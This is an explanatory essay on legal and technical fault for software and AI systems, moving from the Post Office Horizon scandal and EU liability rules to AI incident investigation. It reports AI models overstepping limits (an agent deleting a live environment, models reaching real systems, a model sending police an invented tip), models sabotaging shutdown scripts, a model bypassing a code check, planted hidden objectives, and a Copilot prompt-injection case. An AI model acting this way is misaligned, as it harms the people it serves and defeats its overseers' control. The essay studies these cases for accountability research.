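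In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case in the High Court, that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of the system, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

Fujitsu had recorded many of these problems in a Known Error Log and a large collection of incident tickets. The sub-postmasters had generally not seen these records when they stood trial, so they lacked the documents they needed to rebut the presumption. The Post Office resisted handing over the log even in the civil case.

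In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It concluded that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as an indisputable loss and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more convictions.

### Should courts keep the presumption?

The computer scientists Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas criticised the presumption in 2020. The Law Commission had relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by wrong data entry. They replied that large programs contain many bugs that appear only in unusual conditions and can produce wrong but believable results. They also objected to treating a computer as either working or not working, because the same program can process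 millions of transactions correctly and get one wrong.

Showing that software is generally reliable isn't enough to show that it was right in a particular case. To use invented numbers, suppose a network has 10,000 branches, and each year the software wrongly reports a large shortfall at one in a thousand of them. It is right about 99.9 per cent of the branches, but it creates ten false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another ten, half the shortfalls are false. A court sees only the branches with shortfalls, so a reliability figure for all the branches is little help in deciding whether the person on trial is guilty.

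Mason (2025) adds in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that technologists themselves do not presume that all software is reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and cites a bug in the courts' own IT system that made evidence disappear or seem lost.

The main argument for keeping some presumption is that proving every device works could slow cases down. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government has this concern. A fraud trial, for example, can involve thousands of digital documents. The government suggested distinguishing ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. A text message is mostly a copy of what someone typed, whereas software calculated the Horizon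 shortfalls.

Restoring section 69 would not necessarily have protected the sub-postmasters either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working properly. A witness could have said the same about Horizon without knowing about its bugs. Ladkin and his three co-authors later joined a wider group that proposed disclosure in two stages. The party relying on software would first hand over records such as its known-error logs, audit reports and change logs. It would have to prove that the software was reliable in the case at hand only if these records raised doubts. The proposal avoids a full technical inquiry into every text message and would have given defendants the Known Error Log.

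The Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, with a deadline of 15 April. Its proposals would have kept the presumption for evidence that a device merely captures or records, and limited any change to evidence generated by software, including AI. The government that issued the call left office in 2026. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the call as closed, and the presumption apparently remains in force.

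### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union takes a third approach to civil claims. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and Article 4 defines software as a product. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A false accounting shortfall like those in Horizon would therefore not be enough for a claim.

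The claimant still starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them. Two articles then make this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

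- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

A further presumption matters most for complex software. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure only has to show that the defect or link is *likely*. The Directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This is a large concession to claimants in Germany, where a civil judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

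A driver in St. John's position might benefit from the rule on obvious malfunctions, but only after convincing the court that the car had accelerated by itself and not because the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Disclosure is also limited to evidence at the defendant's disposal. Toyota never had the source code for the Camry's monitor chip, so a claimant would have needed to get it from the supplier. The Directive makes the supplier liable too if its component was defective.

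Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules cover only products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law takes effect on the day of the deadline and covers apps, software and AI systems. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

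### What each rule does to record-keeping

These rules also affect whether a developer has a reason to keep records. Suppose 100 drivers sue over similar crashes, and software caused ten of them. A perfect log would identify those ten crashes, so a manufacturer that kept one would lose ten cases.

If courts required every driver to identify the bug, a manufacturer might lose none of the 100 cases without a log, but it would lose 10 with one. Under Selna's approach, the jury can decide based on the driver's testimony. If jurors believed 30 of the 100 drivers, the manufacturer would lose 30 cases without a log and 10 with one.

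This works only while the software is better than jurors think it is. If software had caused 40 of the crashes, the manufacturer would lose ten more verdicts with the log than without it. Selna's approach therefore gives developers the most reason to keep records when their software is good, and the least when the records would reveal the most faults. He also stopped Toyota from treating its missing records of software failures as evidence in its favour, but did not penalise the company for failing to keep them.

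The English presumption gives an organisation that relies on a computer a reason not to record the computer's faults, because a defendant needs a list of known bugs to rebut it. In August 2013 Simon Clarke, a lawyer advising the Post Office, wrote that he had learned of an instruction to shred minutes of calls about Horizon's problems. He warned the Post Office that it had a duty to record and keep such material. Such a duty works only if someone outside the organisation can discover a breach.

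The Directive punishes a company more clearly for withholding a record than for never making one. If no log exists, the company has nothing to disclose, and the first presumption in Article 10 may not apply. But the company then has little evidence to rebut the other presumptions. Where the law requires a product to log its operation, the Directive's introductory text treats a missing logging function as a breach that can trigger the presumption of a defect. That gives even a developer with poor software a reason to keep records, which neither Selna's ruling nor the English presumption does.

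## What counts as a fault in a learned model?

The two sides in the Toyota cases disagreed about whether software had caused a crash, but they agreed on what a software fault would be. The suspected "full-throttle bug" was a mistake in a check that a programmer had written, so an engineer could compare the check with its purpose. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that produce a learned model's behaviour. No programmer wrote that behaviour, so an engineer has no equivalent line of code to examine.

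### Code that works while the answer does harm

When someone types a question to a chatbot, the program turns the text into numbers and combines them with billions of weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same code produces both helpful and dangerous answers. After a harmful answer, an engineer could check every line of that code and find that it ran as the programmers intended.

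A learned model also has no complete specification. Anyone can work out the right output for any list given to a program that sorts names, but nobody can do this for every message a chatbot might receive, and two careful people may disagree about the right reply to a vague one. Some questions, such as when voter registration closes, have a single right answer. But developers expect even a good model to get some of these wrong, so one wrong answer does not show that the model is worse than it should be.

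Developers may know that a model behaves badly but be unable to find the mistake in its training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. If so, no single change was wrong in the way that a line of code can be.

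### Four tests of fault

A flaw in training counts as a fault, but investigators need a standard to judge whether the training was flawed. There are at least four candidate standards.

Investigators could use the developer's own rules, and find a fault when the model departs from them. This is the easiest test to apply, because the rules existed before the accident and anyone with a copy can check the model's behavior against them. But a developer can pass it by writing permissive rules.

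Investigators could compare the model with a reference, which might be another model or a competent person doing the same job. The verdict depends on the choice of reference. Rival models may share a weakness, as independently written programs often do. The standard also rises as models improve, so an unchanged model can fail a test it used to pass. Human performance is a steadier reference, but a model that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may still make some that no person would.

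Investigators could ask whether the developer could have lowered the error rate at a reasonable cost. If a model causes a certain harm at rate *r*, and an available improvement would have lowered the rate to *s*, then a share (*r* − *s*)/*r* of the harm was avoidable. But reducing one kind of error can increase another, so a fair comparison has to count both. Ezell and colleagues note, for example, that rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse harmless ones too.

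Finally, investigators could ask whether the developer failed to guard against foreseeable misuse, whether careless or malicious. Almost any misuse seems foreseeable after an accident, so they need evidence from before it, such as complaints or the developer's test results.

### One deletion, several verdicts

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent, which is a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks. The shop has two customer databases: "customers_2019" holds all its current orders, and "customers_2024" is a trial copy that the staff abandoned. The owner types "delete the old customer database", meaning the trial copy, and goes to lunch. The agent permanently deletes customers_2019, and the shop has no backup.

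Investigators establish four facts:

- The developer's rules allow the agent to delete data when a user asks it to.
- Given instructions like this one, the agent deletes the wrong database 4 times in 1,000. Rival agents do so 5 times in 1,000, and experienced database administrators once.
- The developer had a training method that would have lowered the agent's rate to 3 in 1,000, at little cost, but did not use it.
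- Customers had complained about similar accidents, but the developer had not added a way to undo a deletion.

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The developer's rules | No fault, because the owner asked for a deletion |
| Comparison with other models | No fault, because rival agents do slightly worse |
| Comparison with a competent person | Fault, because administrators make a quarter as many mistakes |
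| Avoidable error rate | Fault, but with only a 25 per cent chance that it caused this deletion |
| Foreseeable misuse | Fault, because the product made a predictable mistake permanent |

The developer could truthfully say that its model had followed the rules and outperformed its competitors, even though a human expert would have been less likely to destroy the owner's records.

Under the avoidable-error test, a model can have a fault that did not cause the harm. Better training would have prevented one in four wrong deletions, assuming it introduced no new mistakes. A court asking whether the poor training more likely than not caused this deletion would therefore say no.

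The foreseeable-misuse test does not depend on the model's weights. If deleted data had stayed recoverable for a week, the owner would have got her records back, no matter how often the model made this mistake.

### Where the cause can lie

The weights are only one part of an agent. The cause of the deletion could be in any of eight layers, or in several at once.

| Layer | What it does | How it could have led to the deletion |
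|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each possible output | Training made the model likely to go by a database's name without checking its contents |
| Sampling | Draws one output from those probabilities | A question to the owner was the most probable output, but the draw produced a less probable one |
| Serving software | Runs the model on the company's computers | A bug removed the most probable output before the draw |
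| System prompt | Adds the developer's standing instructions to every conversation | It told the agent not to interrupt users with questions |
| Retrieved data | Supplies files, web pages and search results | An outdated file described customers_2019 as unused |
| Tools and permissions | Determine what the agent can do | The agent's account could delete live data |
| User instructions | Set the task | "Old" could describe either database |
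| Human oversight | Lets people approve or stop an action | Nobody had to approve the deletion |

Several of these can be but-for causes of the same deletion, so finding a cause in one layer does not clear the others.

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting such causes into three groups. *System factors* stay the same across uses of the agent and include its training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in what the agent did, and they are causally closest to the harm. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

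The scheme divides cognitive errors into four kinds, and the shop's agent could have made any of them. If it never looked up when the databases were last used, it made an error of observation. If it found that morning's orders but treated them as test data, it made an error of understanding. If it noted in its written reasoning that the instruction was ambiguous and deleted the database anyway, it made an error of decision-making. If it selected the trial copy but entered the wrong name in the command, it made an error of execution.

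None of these labels establishes whether the model was at fault, because cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors. An agent may treat real orders as test data because of its training or because somebody had marked them "test". Investigators who report only that "the agent misunderstood" have not explained why it did.

To go further, investigators need records. A log of what the agent read can show whether it received the dates. Its reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working through a task, may show how it interpreted them. However, the trace does not always match the process that produced the action. Change logs can show whether the problem began with an update.

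Without these records, investigators could only partly explain a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues identified several contributing factors: a malicious email, filters that did not catch it and a model that followed its instructions. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

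Their scheme, which they do not present as complete, has no separate category for sampling or human oversight. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent". Companies that attribute an incident to one layer follow no common method.

### A working model on faulty servers

A model can be free of fault while the product built on it is faulty. In August 2025 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributed the decline to bugs in the software that runs the model:

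- *Routing.* From 5 August, a mistake sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers, the figure reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
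- *Sampling.* A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

These are faults in the ordinary sense, and engineers could correct them without retraining the model. A workaround from December 2024 accidentally hid the compiler bug until August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's effects then varied with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

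Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anyone who had cleared the product in mid-August based on those tests would have relied on a search that was unlikely to find a problem. The company's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic made this finding about its own product. Users could see the bad answers, but only the company could see which server had produced them, so outsiders could not verify the percentages or its statement that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible. Outsiders had more evidence about the compiler bug, because Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced it, shared the program with the engineers who had developed the algorithm, and published an image of it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but did not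 treat that as proof that the model was unaffected. It removed the suspect code there too and acknowledged that the bug might have affected some requests.

### The agent's action or the engineer's permissions

Amazon and its critics disagreed about which layer to blame for a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the Financial Times' account, based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and the agent reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

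Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It added that the interruption had affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 geographic regions. According to the Financial Times text reposted under the heading *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

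Amazon mainly argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but objected that in this case an AI agent had made it. The objection is sound. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were dangerous with or without AI, which is a good reason to fix them, but it does not show that Kiro's action played no part. If Kiro deleted the environment, and leaving it alone would have avoided the interruption, then its action and the permissions were both causes.

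Whether Kiro's action was also a *fault* depends on what the engineer had asked it to do. Deleting the environment might have been reasonable if the engineer had asked for a complete rebuild, but a competent colleague would not have done it if asked for a small correction. In its public reply, Amazon did not disclose the request or describe what Kiro had done.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This change supports Amazon's view that the controls were inadequate, but it doesn't rule out an error by the AI tool, since peer review is meant to catch mistakes by the first person or agent.

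Outsiders could not check either account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon never made its internal report public, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Outsiders could not check the claims in a later dispute either. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The deletion might have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing fact. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

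### The test environment or the model

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models repeatedly described the targets as simulated in their reasoning traces.

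Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. After further analysis, which included rerunning the models from points within the incidents, it concluded that they had acted recklessly and tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on Claude's own statements. The misconfiguration was still a cause, since Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. The company's mistake was to treat the misconfiguration as a reason to play down the models' behaviour. Anthropic looked for the origin of that behaviour in the models' training but found no single root cause.

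In a separate cybersecurity exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This kind of behaviour therefore does not require an accidental connection, which makes it harder to clear the model by blaming the test environment.

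Outsiders had much better evidence here than in the Kiro case. The institute had observed the behaviour itself, and an independent report appeared alongside Anthropic's assessment of the behaviour. For the earlier incidents, Anthropic published the transcript of the incident that worried it most. It also gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

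Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less severe cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

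The developer's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model was not at fault under a narrow reading of those instructions. Anthropic nevertheless classed the submission as something Claude should not have done, which is a stricter standard than its written instructions set. Most people with the same instructions would have known not to send the police invented evidence. Anthropic also failed to guard against a foreseeable risk when it let an agent act on random live websites without forbidding it to submit forms.

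Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore depended on those organisations to confirm or dispute Anthropic's account. The Philadelphia police confirmed that they had received the tip, dated 18 July, and had marked it as spam. In what appears to be another of these cases, Georgia officials disputed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach election data. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), they said the data was free on a public website. If they are right, the model did less wrong than Anthropic's account suggested.

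### The developer interface or the model

Outsiders can check a model's answers more easily when the questions have known answers. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures, which came from a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

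An Anthropic spokesman responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through the interface developers use to build Claude into their own products. If that were right, Claude should have done better on its public website, where the safeguards were active. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar results. This is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, though the comparison was internal.

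Even if the explanation were right, it would not clear the product, because it would only move the cause from the weights to another layer. Anthropic also sells access through the developer interface, and people who use an app built on it may never know which safeguards are missing.

ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude in the same study, which counts against Claude. But the study compared whole products, so the difference does not show that Claude's weights were worse. ChatGPT may have retrieved better sources.

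Anyone can ask a chatbot for a voter registration deadline and look up the correct date, but the chatbot may have changed since it gave the answer under investigation. By the time NPR published its story, Microsoft had changed how Copilot answers questions about elections. A correct answer from Copilot in November would therefore not show that its October answer was correct.

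## Can replaying or inspecting a model clear it?

If a developer has kept the version of a model that was in use during an incident, investigators can replay the incident by running that version again on the recorded inputs. They can do this thousands of times and count what the model does. The Toyota dispute had no equivalent, because nobody could put Bookout back in the same situation on the exit ramp. Investigators can also look for a cause in the model's weights and the calculations it performs.

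### What a replay needs

For the furniture shop whose AI agent deleted the wrong customer database, a replay would have four steps:

1. *Preserve the system.* The investigators keep the exact weights, the software that ran them and the sampling settings.
2. *Preserve what the agent received.* This includes the system prompt, the owner's message, every file the agent read and every result its tools returned.
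3. *Reproduce the event.* The investigators run the agent many times from the same starting point and count how often it deletes customers_2019.
4. *Change one factor.* They remove a file, reword the instruction or swap in another model, then run everything again and compare the rates.

The second step is often the hardest. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026), an essay on investigating models, lists the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. The shop could not meet that minimum because it had no database backup. An agent may also have used live services, such as a website that has since changed. The essay suggests that a language model could simulate the missing responses, but then any difference between the replay and the incident might come from the simulation.

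Even a perfect recording covers only the path the agent took. If the agent opens a different file during a replay, the recording may contain no response to that request.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A chatbot normally draws each token at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If engineers set it to zero, the model always outputs the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same answer.

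A model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, engineers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

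Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer then develops differently.

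The engineers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also affect the answers, and that in models that write out their reasoning, a small early difference can grow into a different line of thought.

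Investigators can repeat an incident exactly only if the developer was already running the model in a repeatable way, and only on matching hardware and software. Otherwise they have to compare how often the harm occurs across repeated runs. If the harm doesn't recur, it may have been a rare output, the recording may be missing some of the model's input, or the servers may have been faulty at the time. A replay on healthy machines would not have reproduced Anthropic's server bugs of August 2025, and would have wrongly cleared the product.

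Investigators can study a harmful output without waiting for it to recur by feeding the recorded text back into the model and reading off the probability it assigns to each token. *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a set of case studies, describes a related method. After each paragraph of a model's reasoning, researchers calculated the probability that the next words would be "But maybe we can cheat". If the preserved model gives a harmful output a probability of practically zero, a fault in the serving software becomes a more likely cause.

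### What a thousand clean replays can show

If investigators replay an incident 1,000 times and the harmful output never recurs, the rule of three lets them be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For a product that handles 200,000 similar sessions a year, that allows up to about 600 harmful outputs a year. To show that the rate is below one in 200,000, they would need about 600,000 clean replays. This is more feasible than test-driving cars for billions of miles, because replays can run in parallel. At a minute per replay, one machine would take 417 days, but 100 machines could finish in just over four days.

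A thousand replays without a harmful output may be almost worthless for explaining a single incident. If a model produces a harmful output once in 200,000 uses and is used 200,000 times a year, it produces one a year on average, and that one could be the incident. The 1,000 replays would then have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing no harmful output even though the model was responsible.

The estimate of 600 also assumes that the replays resemble the other sessions. Repeating one conversation 1,000 times measures the rate only for that conversation. If a phrase that appears in one session in 1,000 always triggers the harm, investigators won't discover this by replaying a conversation without the phrase. To estimate the rate for all users, they have to replay a sample of different sessions.

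Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes a quick way to find rare behaviour introduced by a round of training. Its researchers compare the model's token probabilities before and after the training and exaggerate the difference, so that behaviour that normally occurs once in a million runs appears far more often. Investigators can learn from a positive result what the training encouraged, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A negative result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how likely the method is to detect a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

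### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop restores its database from an old laptop and the agent deletes customers_2019 in 120 of 1,000 replays. The investigators remove the outdated file that described this database as unused, and the count falls to 15. About 88 per cent of the deletions depended on the file, so it was probably a cause of the real one. They put the file back and change the system prompt so that the agent may ask questions. The count falls to 40, so the old prompt was probably a cause too. They then restore the old prompt and replace the model with a rival company's. The rival model deletes the database 110 times, and the difference from 120 could be due to chance. This similar result would not clear the agent if the investigators are judging it against what a competent person would have done.

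Investigators who try dozens of changes will find some large differences by luck. If they pick the most striking difference and report its size from the same runs, they will exaggerate it, so they need to measure it again with fresh runs. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explicitly guarded against this kind of circular analysis when they estimated how 12 features of a situation affect models' tendency to take unauthorised actions.

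### A misbehaving model or a confused one?

Investigators sometimes need to know why a model did something as well as what triggered it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knew that its action violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising. The remedies differ because a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately evading control might get around it.

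The best-known attempt to tell them apart concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had given models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. Many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?* They suspected that the model had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, with nothing to indicate which took priority. They rebuilt the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

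| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Accepting shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the notice comes after the work is finished | 100% |

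The fourth row is the most informative because, if the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped should have brought the resistance back. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs each when given the same clear instructions. By the rule of three, resistance could still occur in up to 0.3 per cent of Gemini's runs and 0.6 per cent of each OpenAI model's, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that more runs might reveal some.

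However, more than one thing changed between the 84 and 100 per cent results. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes stopped responding altogether, apparently to accept the shutdown, and their strict definition counted this as non-compliance. So the new message also told the model to keep requesting problems. Some of the 16 per cent previously counted as non-compliance may have been failed attempts to obey.

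Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance of OpenAI's models but did not end it, even when the instruction was to take priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. A later Palisade paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that across more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, compliance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

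One reader of the DeepMind post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, the clear instruction outweighed that reasoning but did not show that it was absent. One of the researchers behind the post replied that a goal set by the user's prompt is much easier to control than one that a model carries from task to task. Another reader doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, since a person who agrees to hand over a pen during a quiz would not normally hide it.

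The experiment is good evidence that Palisade's results can be explained without a survival drive. It is much weaker evidence that no such drive exists, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim. It also does not clear the models of failing, because an operator who needs to stop a machine has the same problem whether the model is protecting itself or is confused about its priorities.

Investigators can't vary the instructions after an incident outside the laboratory, so their verdict may depend on a default assumption. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of reported incidents, tells its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. This prevents alarmism, but it means some cases classed as errors are really undetermined. The survey also points out that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation as models improve.

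### When changing one factor misleads

*Why did my model do that?* gives an example of causes that hide one another. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. The researchers wanted to know which details prompted the warning.

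Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only slightly, from 65 to 59 per cent. An investigator who stopped there would have cleared the country as a cause. But after the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers and a hint that the company was misleading investors, the same change cut the rate from 19 per cent to 3. The stronger reasons had been enough on their own, as each hunter's shot was. So when removing a factor changes little or nothing, investigators should test it again with the other possible causes removed before ruling it out.

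A change can also have side effects. In another case, a model had to find a secret number and sometimes cheated by reading the file that contained it. When the researchers removed the suggestion that this was a test, cheating fell by 20 percentage points. But the new wording also made the model treat the task as a hacking puzzle, in which reading the file is a normal move. That probably increased cheating, so the effect of the test framing may have been larger than 20 points. The researchers noticed this only because they read the model's reasoning before and after the change.

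The related paper *Model Incrimination* tries to establish a model's motives by testing predictions. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, had to add a file to a code library that already contained many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, it bypassed a check instead of fixing them. It bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, as predicted if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

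The researchers then looked for signs that the model was hiding the shortcut. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence because they did not know the test's detection probability. The model might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up. They advise changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction unless there is strong reason to think that the test would have caught a guilty model.

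### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can estimate that probability by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it, a form of fault seeding. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different access examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

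Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

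| Search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest type of training | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of training | 22.2% |

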